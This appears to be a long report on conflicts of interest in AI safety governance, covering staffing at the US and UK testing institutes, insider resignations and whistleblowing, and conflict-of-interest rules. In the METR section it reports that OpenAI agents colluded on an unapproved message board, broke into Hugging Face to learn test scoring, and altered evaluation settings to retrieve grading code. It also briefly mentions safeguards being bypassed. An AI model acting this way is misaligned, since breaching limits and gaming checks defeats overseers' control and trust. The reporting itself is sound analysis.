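The first director of the American institute, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the Biden White House. In April 2024 the Commerce Department added Christiano as head of AI safety, in charge of designing and running tests of frontier models. The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* listed his qualifications. At OpenAI he had led the language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and started the model-testing project that became METR.

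More recently, Christiano had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. Its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic. Christiano left the trust to join the government.

In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, the technology site VentureBeat reported, from anonymous sources, that some staff and scientists at NIST were threatening to resign over it. They objected mainly to his links to effective altruism, not to OpenAI or Anthropic, and feared those links would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry a great deal about AI causing human extinction. The sources also complained that senior officials had rushed the appointment through.

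No mass resignation followed, and the anonymous account doesn't show how many people objected. Still, the complaint shows that colleagues can distrust a person's beliefs as much as their finances. Christiano could resign from a trust, but that wouldn't change his opinion about extinction. To limit the influence of such opinions, an institute would do better to have people with different views design the tests together than to exclude everyone with a strong opinion.

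Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, under a president who had overturned much of Biden's AI policy. That doesn't suggest political leaders saw him as loyal to one party. Transformer reported that many people thought his small team had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

Kelly moved in the opposite direction, leaving the institute in early 2025 and then taking a job at Anthropic. The institute had signed testing agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI under her leadership in August 2024, so the agreements don't suggest special treatment for her future employer. But her move shows the limits of screening recruits for company ties, because an official who arrives from the White House without any can still leave for a lab whose models the institute tests.

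### Collin Burns's four days

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run it. Burns had worked at OpenAI, where he led research on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. CAISI faces a similar problem in evaluating systems that may be smarter than their testers. He had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to Hansen's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

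The Washington Post reported that the White House forced Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. According to Hansen's summary of the story, officials asked him to resign once the White House realised where he had worked. The Commerce Department gave a different account to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*. It said it had picked Burns but chose another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still in the process of joining. An official's only explanation to Mitchell was that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

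These accounts conflict less than they seem to. New employees often spend their first days on paperwork and training, so Burns could have been four days into the job and still joining. The department didn't deny that he had lost the post, and it didn't explain why it had changed its mind. In November, the Associated Press report carried by ABC News described the director as "hired and then fired within days". The Post's explanation also fits the timing. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and the two sides were in court. The Post is therefore probably right about the main reason, although it relies on unnamed sources and officials may have had other reasons.

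There was a respectable case against appointing Burns. He would have gone almost directly from Anthropic to overseeing tests of its models and those of its main rivals. If he had recused himself from every decision about Anthropic, the centre would have lacked its director's help with one of the few companies that matter most. But his work at Anthropic was on his public LinkedIn profile before anyone chose him, and officials who worried about it could have set conditions or picked somebody else. The administration also kept Christiano, who had once been an Anthropic trustee and an OpenAI team leader, so a general objection to company insiders is an unlikely explanation.

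Whether Burns gave up Anthropic shares to take the job matters a great deal, because doing so would have been a costly signal. The claim that he did is unconfirmed, since neither the department's statement nor the coverage by Mitchell, Hansen and Transformer mentions what happened to any equity he held. Federal ethics rules would probably have required him to sell any shares or stand aside from decisions affecting them, but a future obligation wouldn't show that he had already given them up.

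Whatever happened to his shares, the episode must have made the job less attractive to other lab researchers. Anyone who resigns from a lab to work for the government now has to consider that they could lose the new job within a week because of a quarrel between their old employer and the White House.

### Chris Fall and the vacant post

Fall was almost the opposite kind of candidate. Hansen describes a career at the Office of Naval Research, the White House science office and the Energy Department, where he ran the Office of Science during Trump's first term. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. If company ties had been the centre's main problem, choosing him should have solved it.

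Fall resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reported his departure in July, along with a Commerce official's claim that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April announcement, as Mitchell quoted it, did not suggest this. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that public reporting showed the White House had ousted both men. Khanna (2026) went further than the evidence about Fall, since Axios reported that he resigned and gave no sign that he was forced out.

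Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still hadn't done so in November. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Fall doesn't seem to have had much influence while he was there. Straight Arrow News reported that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic block foreign users from its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the models could do, and his staff seem to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people who had the president's attention, including David Sacks, several business leaders,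 the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. The centre's tests apparently made little difference. Business leaders who wanted to influence the outcome didn't need to place a friend among the testers, because they could go straight to the president's advisers.

### The halt in published reports

In June 2026 administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal story that revealed the instruction. At the time, officials were worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

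Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. The executive order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Some officials complained to the Journal that this duplicated the centre's work. Testers can still warn the public without publishing instructions, as the two institutes did when they reported that they could routinely get round Claude's safeguards.

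Politicians from both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and he praised the centre's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Khanna complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told the centre to study both.

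The halt wasn't complete. In July the American centre and the British institute jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. We can't tell from one exception whether officials had a rule about Chinese models or simply approved that report. But a government that published bad news about foreign models and withheld findings about American ones would give readers a slanted picture, even if everything it published were true.

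The halt is hard to blame on the labs or their former employees. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre only a week earlier, according to Gizmodo, and the known instruction came from government officials. Industry influence is still possible, since a lab might privately have welcomed fewer reports, but the presence of former lab staff isn't enough evidence of it.

### Insiders, money, pay and political backing

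The table compares the two institutes as they stood in the second half of 2026.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Senior people from AI companies | Irving and Leung; Hogarth came from AI investment | Christiano; Burns for four days |
| Yearly money | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | More than three times the American number | Small |
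| Place in government | The prime minister's own department | Inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Public reports | Continuing, though selective | Mostly halted since June |
| Power to make labs act | None | None |

The published budget comparisons differ because they count American funding differently. The centre's regular budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer added $5 million to the American figure, half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, and so put British funding at almost six times the American total. By either comparison, the British institute spends somewhere between $80 million and $90 million.

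Money and staff could explain much of the difference in what the institutes find. Suppose the British testers find six vulnerabilities in a group of new models. An equally skilled team one-third the size should find two on average, and by chance would find none about 14% of the time. The British institute also has almost six times the money and more than three times the people, so it may have nearly twice as much to spend per employee. That could buy a lot of computing power for the slow, repeated attempts that reveal a model's dangerous abilities.

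Pay probably explains less. The British institute has advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, far above most civil service salaries, while most American federal pay scales stop just below $200,000. These maximums are close at recent exchange rates, and a top lab can pay several times as much as either. Both institutes must lose some good candidates because of low pay, but it can't easily explain why the British one recruits so much better. The British institute's greater size and stability may matter more to a researcher who is already accepting a large pay cut.

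The British and American institutes differ most in political backing. The British institute has operated under three prime ministers from two parties, and in July 2026 Andy Burnham's government moved it into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It also works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which can use its findings. The American centre was renamed twice and lost its director twice in about 16 months, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a description of the centre's newest testing agreements from a public website without explanation.

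Comparing two institutes that differ in so many ways can't isolate the effect of each difference, so changes within one institute are more informative. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the American centre lost permission to publish, and its public output nearly stopped. Its insiders, including Christiano, and its small budget had changed little, so the political decision is the obvious cause. The centre also lost a director from Anthropic and then one from government science within a few months, which suggests that its instability didn't depend on where the director came from.

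The benefit of hiring insiders is harder to isolate. The British institute built a respected testing programme in just over a year, which would probably have taken longer with staff who had never trained or tested a large model. But Britain also spent £100 million, and nobody knows what that money would have achieved without former lab employees. The American case suggests that skilled insiders alone are not enough.

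Neither institute has produced public evidence that former employees treat their old companies leniently, but this is only mildly reassuring because both keep many results private. The British institute could run a better check by giving the same test records to two teams, one that includes former employees of the model's developer and one that doesn't. If the first team regularly reached milder conclusions, the institute would have a reason to keep former employees off tests of their old company's models.

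### Independence from government

A government can have its own reasons to want a particular finding from its safety institute, though most critics of insiders worry about the institute becoming too close to companies. TIME pointed out that British ministers are reluctant to antagonise the leaders of AI companies because they hope the companies will invest in Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day it announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Ministers who wanted that partnership to succeed would have put the same pressure on an institute staffed entirely by professors.

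When Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, turned the safety institute into CAISI, he promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The institute's standards were voluntary, so it had never had the power to limit anyone. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department because that goal could conflict with safety.

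Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked the centre's staff for informal reports, an arrangement that creates another risk. A formal line of command at least shows who can give orders, but with an informal one, an official can ask for a softer sentence without leaving a record, and the public will struggle to tell a correction from interference. Such closeness can also be useful. In Britain, Leung was both technology chief and the prime minister's adviser, so she could take a worrying test result directly to the person with the most power to act on it. But her dual role would also have made it awkward for her institute to publish a finding that embarrassed the prime minister.

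A law could protect the American centre from some of this. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House science committee in June 2026, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or quietly drop its work. To protect its findings as well, Congress would have to require the centre to publish them, except for dangerous details, and say who decides which details are dangerous. Burns would have needed a different protection, such as a fixed term that officials could end only for a stated reason.

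## Former insiders, safety nonprofits and staff who work with outside evaluators

Most AI company staff who want to work publicly on safety never apply for a government job like the one Burns lost. Some resign so they can speak freely, and a few of those join or found nonprofits. Others keep their jobs and help outside evaluators understand what the company's models have done. Those who leave can usually speak more freely than those who stay, but they know less about the newest models.

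### Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and joined Google in 2013 when it bought his company. In May 2023, aged 75, he told The New York Times that he had resigned and that part of him regretted his life's work. He thought the article implied that he had left to criticise Google, so he corrected it on Twitter. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly".

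Hinton seems to have held back because he was taking Google's salary and didn't want to hurt its business. He didn't say that anyone at Google had told him to keep quiet. Resigning ends this kind of self-restraint, which a law against punishing whistleblowers doesn't address.

Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google in 2023 was weak evidence of his sincerity, since he was past the usual retirement age and already well off, and so gave up little. People listened because of his expertise, which the Nobel committee recognised with a share of the physics prize the following year. He mostly knew about how neural networks learn in general, so his expertise didn't go out of date when he lost access to Google's unreleased models. Few people who leave AI companies are in that position. A young engineer whose authority comes from having seen the latest model will have much less to offer a year after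 leaving.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Many OpenAI employees were not free to speak after they resigned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes how OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned). More than 500 people may have signed.

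The agreements gave former OpenAI employees the same reason to stay silent whether or not they were happy with the company. The fact that few of them criticised it before May 2024 was therefore not evidence that most were satisfied, though an outsider could have read it that way.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. News outlets estimated the shares at stake at $1.7 million to $2 million, and Kokotajlo said they made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, but wrote that he was "not sure" yet what he would want to say. Risking that much for a freedom he might never use is very good evidence that he was sincere.

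Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May. The next day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity, so Kokotajlo seems to have kept his, though he couldn't have counted on that when he refused to sign. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including him, had approved it. OpenAI then promised to drop the ban on criticism from its standard agreements and to release former staff from it, except where the ban applied to both sides. Anthropic removed similar terms from its own severance agreements that summer.

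On 4 June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism and not retaliate against staff who disclosed information about risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the request on retaliation covered public disclosure of confidential information only "after other processes have failed". Hinton endorsed the letter. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee.

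Four of the five current employees who signed did so anonymously, compared with two of the eight former employees. All four worked at OpenAI. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name and still leads a research team there. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that OpenAI's staff didn't trust the company's assurances about open debate.

The campaign changed the contracts of two leading AI companies within a few months, which is more than most joint statements by executives have achieved. Kokotajlo and Vox deserve more credit than the letter, because OpenAI backed down before the letter came out. AIWI also credits the case with influencing later laws, including California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. That is plausible, but AIWI campaigns for such laws, and California legislators had already included whistleblower protections in an earlier bill, SB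 1047.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the total at 169 million views. That was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike, who resigned in 2024 after co-leading OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI. View counts overstate the audience because one person can account for several views, but no earlier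 resignation over AI safety drew nearly as many.

Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its rivals but feared it would under pressure. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon didn't call the companies' safety work fake, though he thought it was inadequate given the pressure they were under. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* expressed bafflement at the size of the reaction to news that was "not-at-all breaking". Coxon attributed the reaction to timing, because AI agents had recently been escaping from their test environments.

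Coxon's main factual claim was that those building AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make sure that such a system does what people want. His reply leaves little reason to doubt that some senior researchers hold these beliefs, though it doesn't establish that the beliefs are accurate.

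Coxon's finances make him harder to dismiss. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Somebody who only wanted attention could have waited until then, collected the shares and posted the same words. Coxon can say he has nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value, but he still owns equity in OpenAI. Frightening warnings could make him money if they work as advertising, since they would presumably advertise OpenAI too, or lose him money if they lead to strict regulation. It's unclear how big a sacrifice he made, because he has not said what the lost shares were worth or how much OpenAI stock he has.

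A dispute soon followed about who had helped him. On 24 September, Pirate Wires (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* that the public relations firm DEY., which represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking his interviews. One source also said the firm had booked another advocate, Nate Soares, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Coxon had already said that he wasn't working with any third-party organisations.

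Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources, and its founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. So its report is a serious but unproven allegation. If it is true, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, which would be a fair reason to trust him less on anything that only he can confirm. It wouldn't change what Hubinger said or the fact that Coxon gave up the shares.

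Whistleblowers often have publicists. Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research in 2021, had professional help with the press, and critics criticized her for it. But Haugen had copied thousands of pages of company documents, so readers could judge Facebook without trusting her. Coxon published no documents, so his case depends much more on his honesty.

Former employees who warn about AI may be unrepresentative of their colleagues, even if they are honest. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, lists nine other scientists who resigned and warned about AI. Ten people are enough to show that the worry is not peculiar to one man. But newspapers don't list the researchers who saw the same evidence and stayed, or who left quietly for a better salary.

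It is also hard to say what Coxon's resignation achieved. Amodei published his essay on slowing down four days later, and the White House accord followed within three weeks. Coxon may have sped up both, but lab employees had already issued their July statement, and the summer's hacking incidents had given everyone a reason to act.

### Devin Kim's move to the Center for AI Safety

Other insiders leave to work on safety full time at nonprofits. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction, named Devin Kim to the new post of president. He came from Elon Musk's company xAI, where he was an early employee and led work on research infrastructure and tools for post-training, the stage at which developers shape how the finished model behaves. Before that he was an engineer at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

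In the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), Kim said that AI's benefits depend on "getting safety right" and that the center was where that work happened. Hendrycks, the center's executive director, wanted someone who had built advanced systems and could explain them to people without technical training. These are sensible reasons to hire him, because most safety nonprofits can't see inside an AI company, and someone who has run part of one can at least tell them which proposals its engineers would find workable.

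Critics of insiders could easily object to this hire because xAI has had a poor reputation for safety. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic then criticised xAI for launching a new model without publishing a safety report. The researchers worked for competitors, but their criticism seems fair. This does not show that Kim was to blame, since he built tools and infrastructure and may have had no say in launches. He might have joined the center because he disliked what he saw at xAI, but he did not criticise the company in his public statement.

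The announcement doesn't mention whether Kim kept any shares in xAI. Early employees usually receive a lot of equity, and any shares he kept would probably now be SpaceX shares, since SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. A remaining stake would matter more because the center does more than academic research. On the day it appointed Kim, it also set up the Frontier Security Institute to help the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and Congress "acquire, govern, and utilize" advanced AI. The institute has its own director, Isaac Harris, a former naval officer, but Kim's duties include the center's overall strategy and its dealings with national security officials. xAI sells AI to the Pentagon, so if Kim still has a stake, he could profit from advice that his own organisation gives to xAI's customers.

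Hendrycks has handled similar conflicts before. He became an adviser to xAI in 2023 and to Scale AI in 2024, for a salary of one dollar and no shares. In 2024 he also gave up his stake in Gray Swan, an AI security company he had co-founded, after critics said it might profit from SB 1047, which the center's lobbying arm had sponsored. Kim could settle the question about his own finances just as easily by publishing what he owns. But the center's two most senior people would still both have ties to the same two companies, which is a subtler concern.

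### Kokotajlo's forecasting group

Kokotajlo founded his own nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the resulting AI. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. According to Gizmodo, Coxon told Wired that he admired the scenario and might produce something similar.

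A forecasting group doesn't need any company's permission to publish, so it can criticize AI companies more bluntly than an evaluator like METR can. Readers also don't have to trust the group's founder, because they can wait and compare its dated predictions with what happens. This is an advantage over a former employee's general warning, although nobody wants to test the most important predictions by waiting.

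Kokotajlo's record is weak evidence that forecasters need inside knowledge. He built much of his reputation on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay that he wrote before joining OpenAI and that anticipated several features of today's chatbots. His two years there made journalists more interested in his later forecasts and may also have improved them. Anyone relying on those forecasts also has reason to ask whether he still owns the OpenAI shares he once risked losing, because a prediction that AI will soon transform the economy could raise the shares' value.

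### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Former employees and forecasters cannot get some facts. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face could examine the damage to its own systems, but investigators needed OpenAI's records to learn how many agents had taken part and what they were trying to do.

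METR got enough access to answer those questions. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored and less at stealing the answers.

These findings affect what OpenAI needed to fix. A company could dismiss one rogue agent as an anomaly, but when hundreds join in, something is probably wrong with how it trained or supervised them all. The motive also matters because it suggests that the agents put their scores ahead of the limits of the task. In another incident that fits this reading, five agents altered evaluation settings on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July and retrieved private grading code, according to a company statement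 quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

METR's report is also decent evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still publish something embarrassing about it. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in a milder account. But outsiders have to trust that METR saw all the relevant records. METR also had to infer the agents' motives partly from their behaviour and writing, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what drives its behaviour.

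Other companies may hesitate to allow a similar investigation. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A company's lawyers will now warn that whatever it shows an evaluator might later help a prosecutor. That is an argument for requiring such access by law, since a company that volunteers for scrutiny shouldn't end up worse off than one that refuses it.

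### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator with access to a company's records still needs help from the company's staff, because outsiders often don't know which records exist or what an odd entry means. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press described both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an internal investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

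The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how this was done. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator could still send it something that the company's rules protect. A company could also enforce a vague rule strictly against people whose briefings it disliked. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, whether METR was already entitled to see it, and whether OpenAI had overlooked the same conduct in others. The timing alone doesn't show that the messages were about Hugging Face.

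Two of the three had been outside evaluators, Korbak at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. In 2025, while still in those jobs, they led *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. METR's Elizabeth Barnes was a co-author. This background explains why they would be good at working with METR. It might also explain how a disagreement arose, since former evaluators may feel they owe an evaluator more openness than their employer thinks they do.

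California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include nonprofits such as METR. An employee could therefore be at more risk taking a concern to METR, which is probably the organisation best able to understand it, than taking it to an official who has never tested a model.

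OpenAI may have had good grounds for all three dismissals, but the dismissals could still make its models harder to evaluate. Its remaining staff can't see the evidence either. If they don't know which messages to METR could get them fired, their safest course is to send fewer and have a lawyer check each one. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and letting someone independent review the dismissals.

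### Whether to stay or leave

No position gives insiders who want to make AI safer both full knowledge and full freedom, so they have to decide which they need more.

| Position | What they know | What they can say | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee | Past models and internal habits | Opinions, but often not confidential facts | Old contracts, or loss of public interest |
| Nonprofit employee | Published research and whatever companies share | Nearly anything, unless the nonprofit needs access | Donors, or companies that withdraw access |
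| Employee who speaks publicly | Current models and plans | What the employer tolerates | Dismissal |
| Employee who helps an evaluator | Current models, plans and records | Little in public, but the evaluator may publish | Dismissal, or an end to the evaluator's access |

Resigning doesn't fully free insiders to speak. Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement but said he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. Former employees can usually say that a company is reckless but can't publish the test results that would prove it, so their audience has to judge their character, as Coxon's audience did.

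Hubinger seems to show that an employee can stay and speak just as bluntly. His admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was more informative than anything Coxon posted, because he is one of the people responsible for producing that plan. But it was an easy test of Anthropic's tolerance. According to paddo, Amodei agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", so Hubinger was saying something close to what his chief executive already believed. Anthropic would face a harder test if an employee publicly disputed its safety claims about a model it was about to sell.

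Paddo complains that the company accepted the criticism but carried on building. This resembles the position of Hirschman's official doubter, whose colleagues listen politely and change nothing. The argument for staying is that a company will replace anyone who leaves, perhaps with someone less careful. It is strongest for people with authority over safety decisions and weak for someone like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable. By leaving, he may have slowed that work very slightly, and he gave up little influence over safety because he had little.

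Leaving also needn't be permanent. Two of the former OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. They may have concluded that some labs are much safer than others, or that they could do more from inside one. Either way, their public protest didn't make them unemployable in the industry, which should slightly reassure others considering one.

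The cases suggest that whether an insider should stay or leave depends on what outsiders need from them. OpenAI's exit agreements stayed secret until someone left and refused to sign, so an employee using their influence quietly from inside could not have done what Kokotajlo did. The Hugging Face investigation needed a company's records, which resignations could not have supplied. An insider who knows of a specific danger that outsiders could verify will often do more good by staying long enough to get them the evidence through a permitted route. An insider who objects to the AI race itself has less reason to stay, because that objection doesn't depend on secrets and is less convincing from someone on the company's payroll.

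## Rules for managing conflicts of interest

Insiders who join a public body, or advise one while staying at a lab, usually have a conflict of interest. Agencies that evaluate medicines and chemicals have dealt with such conflicts for decades and seldom ban everyone who has one. They mostly combine a few tools, each of which solves part of the problem. AI safety bodies have started to use these tools, but inconsistently.

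### What each tool removes and what it leaves

Disclosure makes an insider's stake public but doesn't remove it. Insiders give up only some privacy by disclosing, which is probably why the practice is so common, but in the coin-jar experiment advisers exaggerated more after they disclosed. Disclosure is more useful if somebody can act on the information in time. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization body that judges whether substances can cause cancer, publishes participants' names and interests about two months before a meeting so that outsiders can report anything a participant left out (IARC, 2019).

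Recusal removes a person from one decision but lets them keep their stake and their job. It suits people whose conflicts are rare. A tester who owns shares in one lab can stand aside when the institute tests that lab's models, but a bad result for a rival could also raise the value of those shares. Recusal works less well for the head of an institute, because the staff who decide in the head's place still know what the head owns.

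Divestment, such as Ian Hogarth's sale of his AI holdings, removes the financial stake but not the friendships or beliefs. It can also be difficult, because shareholders in a private company often can't sell without its permission, and a sale may bring a large tax bill. The US government lets full-time officials postpone that tax if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but part-time advisers don't qualify. Even a diversified fund may hold a lot of Nvidia and Microsoft stock.

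Stepping back from a company temporarily is a much weaker safeguard than selling one's stake in it. In June 2026 the European Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, its special envoy for industrial AI. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026), he agreed to suspend his seats on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027. Someone who expects to return to a board within a year still has a reason to care how the company does. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that 41 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns.

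The EU Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry. In Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, a campaigner from another group alleges that Snabe also owns shares in AI companies worth millions of euros. The Commission says it checked for conflicts before appointing him. In the Commission's defence, Snabe's job is to get European industry to use more AI, and a stake in AI matters less in that role than it would in a safety tester's.

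Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a company and a public body. People can still hope for a job, but delaying the reward gives them less reason to do favours for a future employer, which is relevant given how patent examiners treated theirs. Former senior US officials generally can't lobby their old agency for a year, although they can take a job in the industry immediately. People on leave need a separate rule because they haven't left their public jobs. The European Commission no longer lets its staff take jobs that risk a conflict of interest while they are on temporary leave, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*.

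A limit on the share of members with conflicts of interest prevents them from dominating a panel, but even a 20% cap can leave a company with an advantage. Suppose three of 15 members have ties to the company and always vote its way. The company then needs the support of only five of the other 12 members to win, whereas it would need seven if those 12 voted alone.

Taking away an expert's vote prevents them from voting in their own interest but still lets them speak. This works well if the expert mainly contributes facts, but less well if the other members defer to the expert, as they might to a famous scientist, because the expert can still influence their votes.

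Putting experts with opposing interests on one panel lets them all keep their stakes and relies on each side to expose the other's exaggerations. By Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, this is much better than hearing from two experts with the same bias. But it can create a false balance. In the 1950s, tobacco companies would willingly have supplied a sceptic for every panel on smoking. The method also needs a listener who can tell a good objection from a bad one.

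### US federal law and the drug committees' waivers

American officials can go to prison for breaking the main federal conflict-of-interest law. As FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) explains, the law applies to part-time advisers as well as regular employees. It bars them from taking part in any "particular matter" that could affect their finances. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an employer count as their own, and so do those of a company with which they are negotiating a job.

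A particular matter must focus on specific parties or an identifiable class of parties. A test of one lab's model clearly qualifies, and a rule for the half-dozen companies that build frontier models probably does too. A national strategy on AI and economic growth might be too broad, in which case an adviser who owns shares in a lab could lawfully help write it.

The FDA can waive the ban under one of two tests. For a regular government employee, the interest must be too small to be likely to affect their work. For an outside adviser, the need for the person's services must outweigh the potential conflict. The agency posts each waiver on its website, normally at least 15 days before the meeting, along with the type of interest, the company concerned and a range for the amount. It can also grant a waiver on condition that the person doesn't vote. According to GAO, officials must also check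 for anything that could make a member appear partial.

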